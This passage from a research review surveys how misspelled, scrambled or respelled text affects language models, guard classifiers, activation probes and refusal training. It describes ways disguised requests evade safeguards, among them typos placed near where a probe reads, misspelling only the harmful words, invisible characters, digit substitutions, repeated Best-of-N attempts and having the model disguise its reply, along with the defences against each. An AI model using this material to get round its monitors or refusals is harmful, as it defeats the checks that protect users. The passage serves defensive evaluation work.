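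Zhuo and colleagues also inserted an invisible character after each character of the problems, as a way to discourage students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. The effect varied widely between model families. DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, but Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 93.6% to 10.0%. Llama had handled single-character tokens well, so the added characters must have caused most of its difficulty.

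Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 43.4% when it answered without a separate reasoning stage. In about two-thirds of its answers, it first wrote out a clean version of the problem. When that version was correct, 93% of its final answers were correct, compared with 28% when it contained mistakes. Some of this gap may exist because problems that are easier to restore are also easier to solve.

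The models wrote "the" as one token, even after Zhuo and colleagues gave them an example with every letter separate. A program that removes noise would instead go through the text character by character and delete the extras. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the models first recover the meaning, as the text passes through their layers, and then write it in ordinary words. This fits the gradual recovery that Wei and colleagues found, though neither group established how it works.

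Recovery also became less reliable in longer texts. When Zhuo and colleagues put a long, irrelevant introduction before each problem, Qwen3-30B still scored 93.2% in ordinary spelling. It scored 5.2% when both the introduction and the problem were full of invisible characters.

### Swapped letters and typing errors in 2026

The 2026 studies cover newer models, but they test swapped letters and typing errors instead of thorough scrambling. Zhu and colleagues swapped two neighbouring characters in only a tenth of the words. The table gives accuracy on their four tasks for GPT-5.4, with and without its reasoning mode, and for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

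| Task | GPT-5.4: plain / swapped | GPT-5.4 with reasoning: plain / swapped | Qwen3.5-9B: plain / swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 88% / 87% | 89% / 86% | 88% / 81% |
| Physical common sense | 95% / 88% | 91% / 90% | 89% / 72% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 83% / 86% | 86% / 78% | 86% / 71% |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 97% / 82% | 96% / 73% | 85% / 57% |

Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only 100 questions per task, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. On the three tasks without arithmetic, GPT-5.4 lost about 2 points on average without reasoning and 4 with it, while Qwen3.5-9B lost 13.

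The arithmetic losses are partly an effect of the test, because the swaps could also change numbers. If "48" becomes "84", a model can read the problem correctly and still get the wrong answer, as a person would. Zhu and colleagues examined problems that four smaller models had solved in ordinary spelling. The models got 77% of these problems wrong when a swap had affected a number. When swaps had affected only words, they still got 33% wrong, which is a lot for such small changes.

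The size of the losses also varied between experiments. In the main test, swaps lowered Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic score from 69.8% to 42.0%. In a smaller test with the same model, type of problem and share of altered words, the score fell only from 69.4% to 68.2%. The exact figures are therefore less reliable than the general pattern.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typing errors but left equations and other mathematical expressions intact. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, by about 2%, even though each word had a 50% chance of being altered. This result is probably a better guide to how well a strong model reads badly typed text.

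Reasoning made spelling errors more harmful in one study, but slightly reduced the harm from a mix of text errors in the other. Turning on GPT-5.4's reasoning mode increased its loss from 5.0 to 8.7 points when letters were swapped, and from 9.3 to 14.7 points when letters were replaced by neighbouring keys. Zhu and colleagues think that a misreading at the start carries through the later steps. But when Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss from typing errors, missing words and extra spaces fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The studies used different models, tasks and errors, so it is unclear whether reasoning helps.

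### Which misspellings do the most harm

Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to unusual tokens. In one of their examples, typing errors lengthened a problem from 48 tokens to 63. Length alone does not explain the losses, because adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" hardly changed the models' accuracy.

The new pieces also change the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token influences the processing of others. Misspelled words received a disproportionate share of it. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the attention to unusual tokens, accuracy fell by as much as 31 points, because the model had been using the fragments to work out the word. Wei and colleagues similarly found that the more they scrambled a word, the more attention went to the word's own pieces.

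Breaking a word into more pieces does not always make it harder for a language model to read. Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B text with errors like those a scanner makes when it mistakes one character for another. These errors broke words into more pieces than swapped letters did, but the model scored 93% on arithmetic with a fifth of the words altered, compared with 95% on clean text. It scored 79% with letters swapped in a tenth of the words. Zhu and colleagues think the model had seen the pieces produced by scanner errors before. If so, common substitutions such as "m0rtgage" may be easier for a language model to read than scrambled words. However, the test used only 100 problems, and some swaps presumably changed the numbers in them.

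The effect of errors also depends on which words contain them. Zhu and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems, then swapped letters either in those sentences or in the part needed for the answer. Errors in the needed part lowered scores by 21 points, compared with 2.5 for errors in the irrelevant sentences. A model can often do without one misspelled word if the text repeats the information elsewhere. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), which tests models built to make quick decisions, reports a similar pattern. Altering 20% of the characters changed a small model's decision in 28% of cases on one test of logical inference, but in no more than 3% of medical cases, where several symptoms pointed to the same answer.

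### Size and family

In tests by Cao and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues, larger models generally read disguised text better than smaller ones from the same family. But differences between families could outweigh size, and Llama-3.1-70B did far worse with invisible characters than the smaller Qwen3-30B. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* also found that larger models coped better with heavy typing errors, which changed 16.0% of decisions in a model with 0.8 billion parameters, 8.0% in one with 4 billion and 6.0% in one with 9 billion.

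Other results from 2026 are less consistent. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear correlation between a model's size and how well it handled altered questions, including misspelled ones. Gemma-2-2B did well on several tests, while the much larger Phi-4 was among the more vulnerable models. Romanou and colleagues measured the effect of the most damaging of several word-level changes, which included typing errors, split words and missing words. The average loss was 9.3 points for the smallest Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, and 7.5 for one with 32 billion. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points, and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3.

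Language may also matter, but there is less evidence on it. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text and found that heavy typing errors lowered their accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 points. One of the models, Gemma-3-27B, lost less accuracy with many errors than with few.

The widest spread comes from *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which tested 41 models on sorting users' requests by what the user wanted. This is closer to a content classifier's job than arithmetic is. Four models of nearly the same size lost very different amounts of accuracy to typing errors:

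| Model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 25.9 |

The test used 500 requests and one random set of errors, so repeating it would change the exact figures. But the gap between 1.3 and 25.9 points is too large to be mostly luck. Three of the four models belong to the Qwen line or derive from it, so training is a more likely cause of the gap than how the models split words. Accuracy on clean text did not predict how much a model would lose, since Qwen2-7B had the highest of all 41 models but lost nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B.

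A developer therefore has to test a particular model to find out whether it can read scrambled text. If a small guard model protects a larger one, the developer has to test both.

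## Do LLM-based content classifiers catch scrambled text?

Most classifiers built on language models do worse on misspelled text than on ordinary text. In tests from 2025, the drop ranged from about 1 to about 40 points on a 100-point scale. A classifier's size explains little of this variation. Training on disguised text can help a great deal, and a probe's performance depends heavily on where in the text it reads.

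These tests mix letter swaps with other changes, such as missing letters and look-alike characters, so none of them shows what scrambling does by itself.

### Guard models

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists altered characters and word boundaries among the ways people get past guard models, but gives no measurements. In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) tested guard models on 900 Polish texts, 700 harmful and 200 harmless, from a collection of mostly chatbot replies. They also made a second version of each text with 1 to 20 random errors, including keyboard slips, missing accents, and added, dropped and swapped letters. On average, the errors changed about 8% of the characters.

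Their score is based on F1, which combines a classifier's detection rate R with its precision P, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of this figure and the same figure for the harmless texts. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that called all 900 texts harmful would score 0.44.

| Guard model | Ordinary spelling | With errors |
|---|---|---|
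| HerBERT, trained on 6,487 Polish texts | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | 0.871 | 0.814 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on the same 6,487 texts | 0.889 | 0.782 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 0.745 | 0.665 |

HerBERT, a Polish version of BERT, lost the least, although it has only about 0.1 billion parameters and Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion. Llama Guard lost nearly eight times as much after training on the same examples, so those examples don't explain the difference. A Llama model that its developers had already adapted to Polish still fell from 0.815 to 0.721, so familiarity with Polish isn't enough to prevent the loss.

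When Krasnodębska and colleagues added about 143,000 translated training examples, Llama Guard improved on both versions of the test. HerBERT improved slightly on ordinary spelling, but its score on the texts with errors fell from 0.913 to 0.879.

Macro F1 also doesn't distinguish between missed harmful texts and false alarms. In a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, a classifier that misses 30 harmful texts and flags no harmless ones scores 0.85, and so does one that catches every harmful text but flags 30 harmless ones. The first would let disguised text through, while the second would block people who type badly. Krasnodębska and colleagues don't report separate detection and false positive rates, so their results don't show which kind of mistake the classifiers made.

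The largest effect of training comes from a Korean experiment. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, studied disguised text from sites such as Booking.com and Google Maps and turned the disguises they found into rules a program could apply. Some rules replaced characters with others that look or sound similar, and one reordered syllables, which is the nearest Korean equivalent of scrambling. Each test sentence combined two to four kinds of disguise. The table shows F1 scores (0 to 100) for a toxicity classifier built on XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT.

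| Training text | Ordinary test | Disguised test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Korean | 95.1 | 53.7 |
| Disguised Korean | 96.3 | 89.6 |

After training on ordinary Korean, the classifier did little better on disguised text than random guessing. Training on disguised text recovered most of the loss without lowering its score on ordinary text. As in Lees and colleagues' test of Perspective, the program had disguised the harmless sentences too. But the same rules produced the training and test sentences, so the 89.6 score measures performance on tricks the developers already knew about. The classifier would probably do worse on a new trick.

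*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard that checks text for harmful content in two steps. An OpenAI model first converts the text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. A much smaller classifier, with 0.85 million parameters, then uses the embedding to predict whether the text is harmful. The Singapore government uses this guard in its own services.

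Tan and colleagues tested the guard by randomly changing capitals, punctuation and spelling in a set of comments in Singlish, Singapore's mixture of English and other languages. The F1 score fell only from 87.1 to 85.6 for the guard and from 64.0 to 52.2 for OpenAI's moderation service, but rose from 58.4 to 64.2 for the previous version of LionGuard. The score can rise when errors make a classifier flag more comments overall, both harmful and harmless. Tan and colleagues don't report the false positive rates that would show whether this happened.

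### General models as judges

A developer can also ask a general model whether a text is harmful, without training it for the task. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested four OpenAI models this way on the same Polish texts. OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, but within the GPT-4.1 family, "mini" is smaller than the full model and "nano" is smaller still.

| Model | Ordinary spelling | With errors |
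|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.826 | 0.792 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.810 | 0.741 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.690 | 0.703 |

The full GPT-4.1 lost far more than its smaller relatives. Neither definitions of each kind of harm nor an example of each helped, with scores of 0.506 and 0.542 respectively on the texts with errors. GPT-4.1 could probably read the texts, since it is the most capable of the four models and the errors were moderate. Perhaps it judged them differently. Krasnodębska and colleagues do not explain the result, and without detection rates it is unclear whether GPT-4.1 missed harmful texts or flagged harmless ones.

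The Korean experiment also suggests that reading disguised text and judging whether it is toxic are separate skills. GPT-4.1 was better than the three other models tested at restoring disguised sentences to ordinary Korean. But small classifiers trained on disguised text came close to GPT-4.1 or beat it at labeling sentences as toxic or harmless, even when GPT-4.1 was given five examples.

*BanglaShield* (2026) compares general models with dedicated guards on Bangla, including Bangla written in Latin letters. Changing the script is different from scrambling the spelling, so the results are only weak evidence about scrambled text, but this is one of the few comparisons that measures both harmful requests let through and acceptable ones blocked. When the general models screened requests for themselves, they let most of the harmful ones through and blocked between 5% and 29% of those that were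 merely offensive and deserved an answer. Two dedicated guards cut the share of harmful requests answered to between 16.5% and 22.6%, but blocked up to 63% of the merely offensive ones.

### Does a small guard miss what a larger model can read?

It could, because the guard is often the smaller model, and smaller models generally read scrambled text less well.

The best evidence that larger classifiers cope better with unfamiliar text comes from Anthropic's first system of this kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers of five sizes from the same model family on the same amount of data. At a fixed false positive rate, the larger classifiers caught more harmful requests. They also coped better with disguises missing from their training data. The disguises included ciphers, translations and rewordings, so the result concerns unfamiliar text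 in general.

In other comparisons, smaller guards did better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten published guards and found that the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma outperformed the 9-billion version, and the 1-billion Llama Guard 3 outperformed the 8-billion one. These results don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's, because published guards may differ in training as well as size. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard overall, fell from 85.3% on the full test to 33.8% on prompts that did not come from public datasets. Familiarity with the test material can evidently affect accuracy far more than a difference of a few billion parameters.

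A guard also has an easier task than the main model. It may be able to recognise what a scrambled question about buying a replica watch is about from just "replica" and "watch", whereas the main model has to recover most of the details to answer it. A small guard could therefore be worse than the main model at reading scrambled text and still read it well enough to identify the topic.

To confirm the argument, a researcher would have to give both models the same requests in ordinary and scrambled spelling, and include harmless requests to hold the false positive rate at 1%. If the argument is right, the guard should miss the scrambled versions of many harmful requests that it catches in ordinary spelling and that the main model understands in both. Repeating the test with guards of several sizes, all trained on the same data, would show whether size is the cause. If a small guard caught these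 requests in both spellings after training on scrambled text, the problem would be its training.

The test would also need to record which requests the main model answers, because a guard adds nothing by catching requests that the model would have refused anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) examines this for reworded requests. Llama Guard 3 8B caught only 5% of 105 harmful requests that a model had answered. Further training on harmful requests in varied wording raised this to 99%, but the guard then flagged 38% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. Adding harmless examples in varied wording to the training cut that figure to about 1%, and the guard still caught about 90% of the harmful requests. However, it flagged about 30% of a separate set of harmless prompts, up from 1.6% before any of this training. A guard trained on scrambled text would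 presumably also need harmless scrambled examples, so that it doesn't flag text just for being scrambled.

### Probes and ordinary typos

A probe uses the main model's own activations but can still fail on text the model understands. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured this with 168,440 examples from 29 public datasets. About a third were malicious, including scams, harmful requests and attempts to override a model's instructions. The rest were ordinary, such as emails, coding questions and customer-service chats.

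Their basic probe reads the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at a single point, the last token of the user's message. It calculates

score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations and w and b are numbers the probe has learned from examples. If the score is above a threshold, the probe flags the message. David and colleagues trained it on four-fifths of the examples and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times so that every example served once as a test.

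They then added an average of 3.3 small errors to each test message, such as mistyped letters, a misplaced capital or changed closing punctuation, mostly near the end of the message. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. At a 5% false positive rate, it fell only from 99.5% to 96.7%, so the errors mostly moved messages from just above a strict threshold to just below it.

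The language models themselves had little trouble with the errors. In a separate check, three models answered 100 prompts written in ordinary spelling and with two kinds of errors. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the replies and judged that the models had understood the request the same way in 94.6% of cases.

### Why a typo disturbs a probe

A list of activations can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. David and colleagues found that a typo hardly changes the arrow's length but turns it sharply. At the mistyped token, it turned by an average of 43 to 56 degrees in the three models they examined. The arrows at the ends of two unrelated prompts differed by an average of 34.6 degrees.

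If the arrow has length R and turns by an angle θ, its tip moves by

distance ≈ 2R sin(θ/2)

Turning the arrow by 50 degrees moves its tip by about 85% of the arrow's length. The probe's score can change by at most this distance times the length of w, so a large turn can push a message across the threshold.

The disturbance from a typo had fallen below 15% of its original size about ten tokens later. A typo ten tokens before the end of a message rotated the activations at the end by only 4.7 degrees, a shift of about 8% of their length. Replacing a closing question mark with a slash rotated them by 26.4 degrees, because the change was right next to the point where the probe reads them.

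David and colleagues measured the turn at the typo itself using only typos that left the word's token count unchanged. Scrambling usually splits a word into more tokens, so its effect could be larger or last longer.

### Three remedies

One remedy is for the probe to read more of the message. David and colleagues compared the basic probe with four others, using designs from Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini. They also ran a heavier test, with a typo in every second word. The table shows how many percentage points each probe's detection rate fell, at a 1% false positive rate.

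| What the probe reads | Few errors, near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Average over the whole message | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Whole message, weighted by learned importance | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Strongest signals in the whole message | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging dilutes a few errors. If 3 tokens out of 100 change, the average moves by only 3% of the typical change, but if half the tokens change, it moves by 50%. A plain average can't give the damaged tokens less weight, and David and colleagues attribute the 16.8-point loss to this limitation. It can't be the whole explanation, because the plain average of the last 16 tokens has the same limitation and lost only 4.5 points. The probe that averaged over the whole message also put each token through a small neural network first, which may have increased the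 loss.

A more complicated probe did not help if it still read only the last token. David and colleagues replaced the basic formula with a small neural network that read the same token, which lost 12.5 points.

The second remedy is to train on typos. David and colleagues retrained the last-token probe on messages with random combinations of similar errors. It then detected 97.5% of malicious messages without errors and 93.8% of those with them, a drop of 3.7 points, compared with 12.0 before retraining. Retraining did not reduce its performance on clean text.

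The third remedy relies on the disturbance fading. The system adds a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the user's message and reads the model's activations at the end of it. It then discards the passage, so the model's reply is unaffected. A probe trained on these activations detected 99.3% of clean malicious messages and 98.7% of those with errors. The extra processing took less than 4 milliseconds when the system handled one request at a time and 71 to 135 milliseconds when it handled 32 together.

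The losses of 3.7 and 0.6 points come from the test with a few errors near the end. Fully scrambled text is more like the test with a typo in every second word, since scrambling damages almost every long word. In that test, the best probe still lost 3.8 points, and it is uncertain how well training on typos or reading later would work. Reading later lets the disturbance from each typo fade, but it can't restore a word the model failed to decode.

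People who want to get past a probe can also choose which words to misspell. David and colleagues cite another 2026 study, in which Yu and colleagues altered only the words that made a request harmful. The accuracy of probes on four models fell from about 95% to about 80%.

Unfamiliar material caused a much larger loss than typos did. David and colleagues retrained the probes 29 times, each time leaving out a different dataset and testing on it. Even without typos, overall accuracy fell from above 99% to between 77% and 82%, depending on the probe. On the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless messages, the last-token probe detected an average of only 38.9% of malicious messages at a 1% false positive rate. The typos near the end lowered detection by another 3.5 points. Reading later raised detection to 47.2%. The 97.4% in the main experiment therefore applies only to messages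 that resemble the training data.

### Checking the reply

A guard that checks replies usually gets easier text than one that checks requests, because models tend to answer in ordinary spelling. The models in Zhuo and colleagues' study did so even when given prompts full of invisible characters. Such a guard can assess a harmful answer without decoding the scrambled request.

Anthropic's 2025 system used both kinds of guard. Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained them on artificial examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. They also translated, reworded and disguised many of the examples. The reply guard gives a new score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

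Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get past an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten test questions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues later took a random tenth of these people's prompts and measured how often the prompts succeeded against different combinations of safeguards.

| Safeguards | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
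| Refusal training and a request guard | 2% |
| Refusal training, a request guard and a reply guard | 0.5% |

The reply guard stopped about three-quarters of the attempts that got past everything else. The success rate without safeguards was only 16%, probably because many people changed the meaning of the questions while trying to disguise them. These figures come from a version that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product. A later version kept both guards but refused far less.

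That later version gives more direct evidence of how the two guards differ. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested it on kinds of disguise left out of its training. As expected, the request guard did worse on these than on familiar disguises, but the reply guard did better. The researchers suggest two reasons. A disguise that is new to the request guard may still lead to a fairly normal reply that is familiar to the reply guard. Many of the unfamiliar disguises also made the model answer badly, and the odd answers may have looked more suspicious.

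Scrambling should work in much the same way, but this is a prediction, because Sharma, Tong and colleagues did not report separate results for it.

A reply guard can act too late, since the user may already have read something harmful before the guard stops the answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined the text that users would have received before the cutoff and found it harmful in about 1.2% of attempts.

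### When the reply is disguised too

The advantage disappears if the user persuades the model to disguise its answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that people had done this to Anthropic's first system. Some of the disguised answers made sense only alongside the request, so a classifier that checked only the answer could not recognise them.

The solution was an exchange classifier, a guard that checks the request, then reads the request and reply together as the model writes the reply. In tests with paid attackers, the older pair of guards had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries. The exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, less than half the rate, though two failures are too few for a precise comparison. It cost about 50% more to run.

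Anthropic reduced the computation needed by putting a probe in front of the classifier. In the final system, the probe monitors every conversation and passes about 5.5% to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Attackers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so together they caught more than either did alone. If this holds for misspelled text, a spelling that gets past one may not get past the other.

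This probe should also be less sensitive to isolated typos than the last-token probe in David and colleagues' experiment, because its developers trained it to average its scores over 16 tokens. But Cunningham and colleagues give no separate results for misspelled or scrambled text.

Plain spelling doesn't guarantee a correct judgement either. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) points out that guards can judge a reply differently when it is reworded, even if its meaning stays the same. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding retrieved documents to the text guards had to check changed their verdicts on an average of 10.9% of requests and 8.4% of replies. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable guard for requests but the least stable for replies, so a developer who has tested a guard on scrambled requests still has to test it on replies.

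## Does refusal training hold when a request is scrambled?

Models refuse harmful requests much less often when the requests are respelled, but most of the replies they give instead are not harmful. In a November 2026 test, ten open models (ones that anyone can download and run) refused 98% of harmful requests in ordinary English, but 48% of the same requests when digits replaced some of the letters. Nearly all their other replies to the respelled requests were off topic.

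The test used small and medium-sized models and did not include scrambling. There seems to be no published figure for how often the strongest current models refuse scrambled requests.

It would be puzzling if a model failed to refuse a harmful request because it was scrambled, since a model that can answer the request should understand it well enough to refuse.

### Why understanding might go further than refusing

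Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed an explanation they call mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from an enormous and varied collection of text, including typing errors, codes and other unusual writing. Its later safety training uses a smaller and less varied set of examples. The model may therefore learn to follow instructions in forms that rarely appeared in its safety training. When a harmful request is written in one of those forms, the model follows it as it would any other instruction.

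The clearest example is a standard computer encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits that people can't read. GPT-3.5 couldn't interpret most encoded requests. GPT-4 could, and it answered some harmful ones that it refused in plain English. If the explanation is right, a more capable model can be less safe on disguised text than a weaker one because it can read more of it.

Making models larger would not solve this problem. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argue that safety measures, including separate filters, must be as sophisticated as the model, a principle they call safety-capability parity. Because the models were proprietary, the researchers could support the explanation only indirectly, from the models' behaviour.

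Their evidence was much weaker for respelling than for encoding. GPT-4 answered 3 of 32 harmful requests when digits and symbols replaced letters, and 1 of the same 32 in plain spelling. Claude v1.3 refused all 32 in both versions. GPT-4's result could easily be luck, because if four answers fell at random between the two groups, at least three would land in the respelled group about 31% of the time.

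Besides chance, a test might also record fewer refusals because the model misreads the request and replies to something else, or because the grader misreads the replies. The replies can help separate these explanations. If the model understands respelled requests but fails to refuse them, harmful answers should become more common as refusals become rarer, whereas if it misreads the requests, the increase should be in irrelevant replies.

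### Most of the lost refusals were misreadings

In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) tested these explanations on ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model received 200 harmful requests in six written forms: ordinary English, English with digits for some letters, and Arabic and Hindi, each in both its own script and Latin letters. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the 12,000 replies into four groups.

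| How the request was written | Refused | Answered | About something else | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| English with digits for some letters | 47.8% | 0.4% | 51.8% | 0.0% |
| Arabic script | 93.2% | 5.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Arabic in Latin letters | 25.4% | 5.0% | 64.2% | 5.5% |
| Hindi script | 92.5% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 31.8% | 8.7% | 57.5% | 2.1% |

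When English requests were respelled, refusals fell by half, but answers also fell, from 2.0% to 0.4%. When a model either answered or refused a respelled request, it refused about 99% of the time (47.8 out of 48.2). This fits misreading much better than mismatched generalisation.

If every reply other than a refusal counted as a failure, these models would have a 52% failure rate on respelled English. Even the 0.4% may overstate the danger, because a reply can address a harmful request without helping anyone carry it out. Across all six forms, 548 of the 12,000 replies addressed the request, but another grader found specific, usable harmful content in only 116, or 1.0% of all replies.

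Gemma-2-9B refused 89% of the respelled English requests and Llama-3.2-3B refused 88%, while Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each refused 16%. Size doesn't explain the gap, since Llama-3.2-3B is smaller than either Qwen model.

A model's ability to read the disguise probably explains more of the variation in refusals. Across the ten models, those that responded sensibly to more of the harmless requests in Latin-letter Arabic also tended to refuse more of the harmful ones. The correlation was 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match, although ten models are a small sample.

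### Able to read, but only when asked

The models could often read the respelled requests. Bin Safi tested this by showing each model a respelled request with four possible meanings and checking which one the model gave the highest probability. The three wrong meanings were similar harmful requests, so recognising a few words was not enough to find the right one. The test recorded only the probabilities of the four answer letters, so the model could not refuse.

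Some models couldn't handle this kind of question even in plain spelling, and Bin Safi excluded those results. In each of the remaining twelve combinations of model and disguise, the model identified the right meaning more often than it answered or refused the request in normal use. The gap ranged from 22 to 80.5 percentage points. Qwen3-4B, for example, identified the meaning of 78.5% of the Arabic requests in Latin letters but refused only 5% of them, compared with 94% of the same requests in Arabic script.

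A model might have done this by matching sounds, because Arabic written in Latin letters sounds like the original. When the four possible meanings were in English, Qwen3-4B's score fell to 56.5%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

The models refused only 18.0% of the requests whose meaning they had identified, and 8.1% of the others. They seem to have been able to work out what a respelled request meant when asked to, but often failed to when they just had to reply.

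If that is the problem, making the model decode the request first should bring refusals back. Bin Safi had five models rewrite each disguised request in ordinary form, then gave each model its own rewrite to answer. With three disguises, this made fifteen comparisons of 50 requests each. Refusals rose in eleven, stayed the same in one and fell in three.

Decoding the requests first raised refusals most for Gemma-3-4B on Hindi in Latin letters, from 34% to 86%. The model refused 100% of the requests in Hindi script, so decoding closed 79% of the gap. Gains were smaller where the models decoded badly. For example, when a model turned a harmful keyword into a harmless phrase, it gave a harmless answer to the wrong question.

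Refusal training therefore still worked in these models, as long as they had properly read the request. It is less certain that this applies to scrambling, because the most similar of the three disguises, the one with digits, leaves every letter position intact.

The result may also be weak evidence about stronger models. GPT-4 could already read Cao and colleagues' scrambled news passages well in 2023, so a strong model probably wouldn't misread half of a set of short scrambled requests. Mismatched generalisation is the more important possibility for such a model.

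### When a model does understand the request

The results for Gemma-3-27B, the largest model in Bin Safi's test, give some support to this concern. The model replied to the substance of 88% of the Arabic requests in Latin letters, more than any other model. It refused 74% and answered 14%, so it answered about one in six of the requests it engaged with. It had refused 97% when the requests were in Arabic script. Of its 200 replies to the Latin-letter requests, 8 (4%) contained specific harmful content.

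Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt would predict this for a model that reads disguised requests well. But the same model refused 78% of the English requests with digits and answered almost none, so reading a disguised request well doesn't always lead to more harmful answers.

Models also seem to refuse respelled text through a partly different internal process. The difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests gives a direction associated with refusing. Researchers can remove that direction to test how much the model's refusals depend on it. Bin Safi computed the direction from requests in ordinary spelling. Removing it from Llama-3.2-3B turned 22% to 30% of the model's refusals of ordinary English into answers, but no more than 2% of its refusals of respelled English.

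The model still refused, so this is not a safety failure, but it means developers can't assume that changing how a model refuses plain requests will also change how it refuses respelled ones.

*HARC* (2026) reports that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. A prompt written to get past a model's refusals can register as harmless before the model starts to reply. The model may recognise harmful content only while writing the answer, too late to trigger a refusal. *HARC*'s method links the two representations so that recognising harm leads to refusing. It outperformed six other methods against four kinds of attack, although these results are not specific to respelling.

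Direct examples with misspelled English are rare. In the probe study, David and colleagues give one example of a malicious message that Llama-3.1-8B did not refuse when every second word had a typo, but a single example can't show how often this happens.

### Can the grader read the request?

A grader has to understand a disguised request to judge whether the reply is about it. Bin Safi had Claude Opus 4.8 check 464 of Gemini's labels. The two graders agreed on whether the reply had engaged with the request in 99.1% of cases for ordinary English but only 80.2% for English with digits. This disagreement makes small differences between models unreliable, but it isn't large enough to explain why half the refusals disappeared.

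Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt graded all the models' replies by hand and kept a separate category for unclear ones. When requests were encoded with a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another, 62% of GPT-4's replies and 91% of Claude v1.3's were unclear. A grader with only two categories, refused and complied, would have misclassified these replies.

### One attempt or a thousand

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. A low failure rate on single attempts therefore gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying.

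Suppose a model fails on each attempt with probability p. It behaves safely with probability 1 − p, and it behaves safely on all of n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1%, this grows as follows:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of plain harmful requests asked once and with 78% when they tried up to 10,000 altered versions of each. They attribute the increase to the added variation, not to any one alteration. When they repeated prompts that had worked, only about 20% of the repeats worked again. Most of these prompts evidently made the model's training more likely to fail but did not reliably get past it, so their first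 success was partly luck.

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) describes the same effect on a smaller scale. Two GPT-4-series models refused more than 94% of the time in about 3,200 tests with slightly altered prompts, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one altered version that the model did not refuse.

The formula also applies to the grader's errors. If a grader wrongly marks one safe reply in a thousand as harmful, a test with 1,000 attempts per request has a 63% chance of recording at least one failure for a model that never fails. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues checked every apparent failure by hand.

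### Why the simple formula misleads

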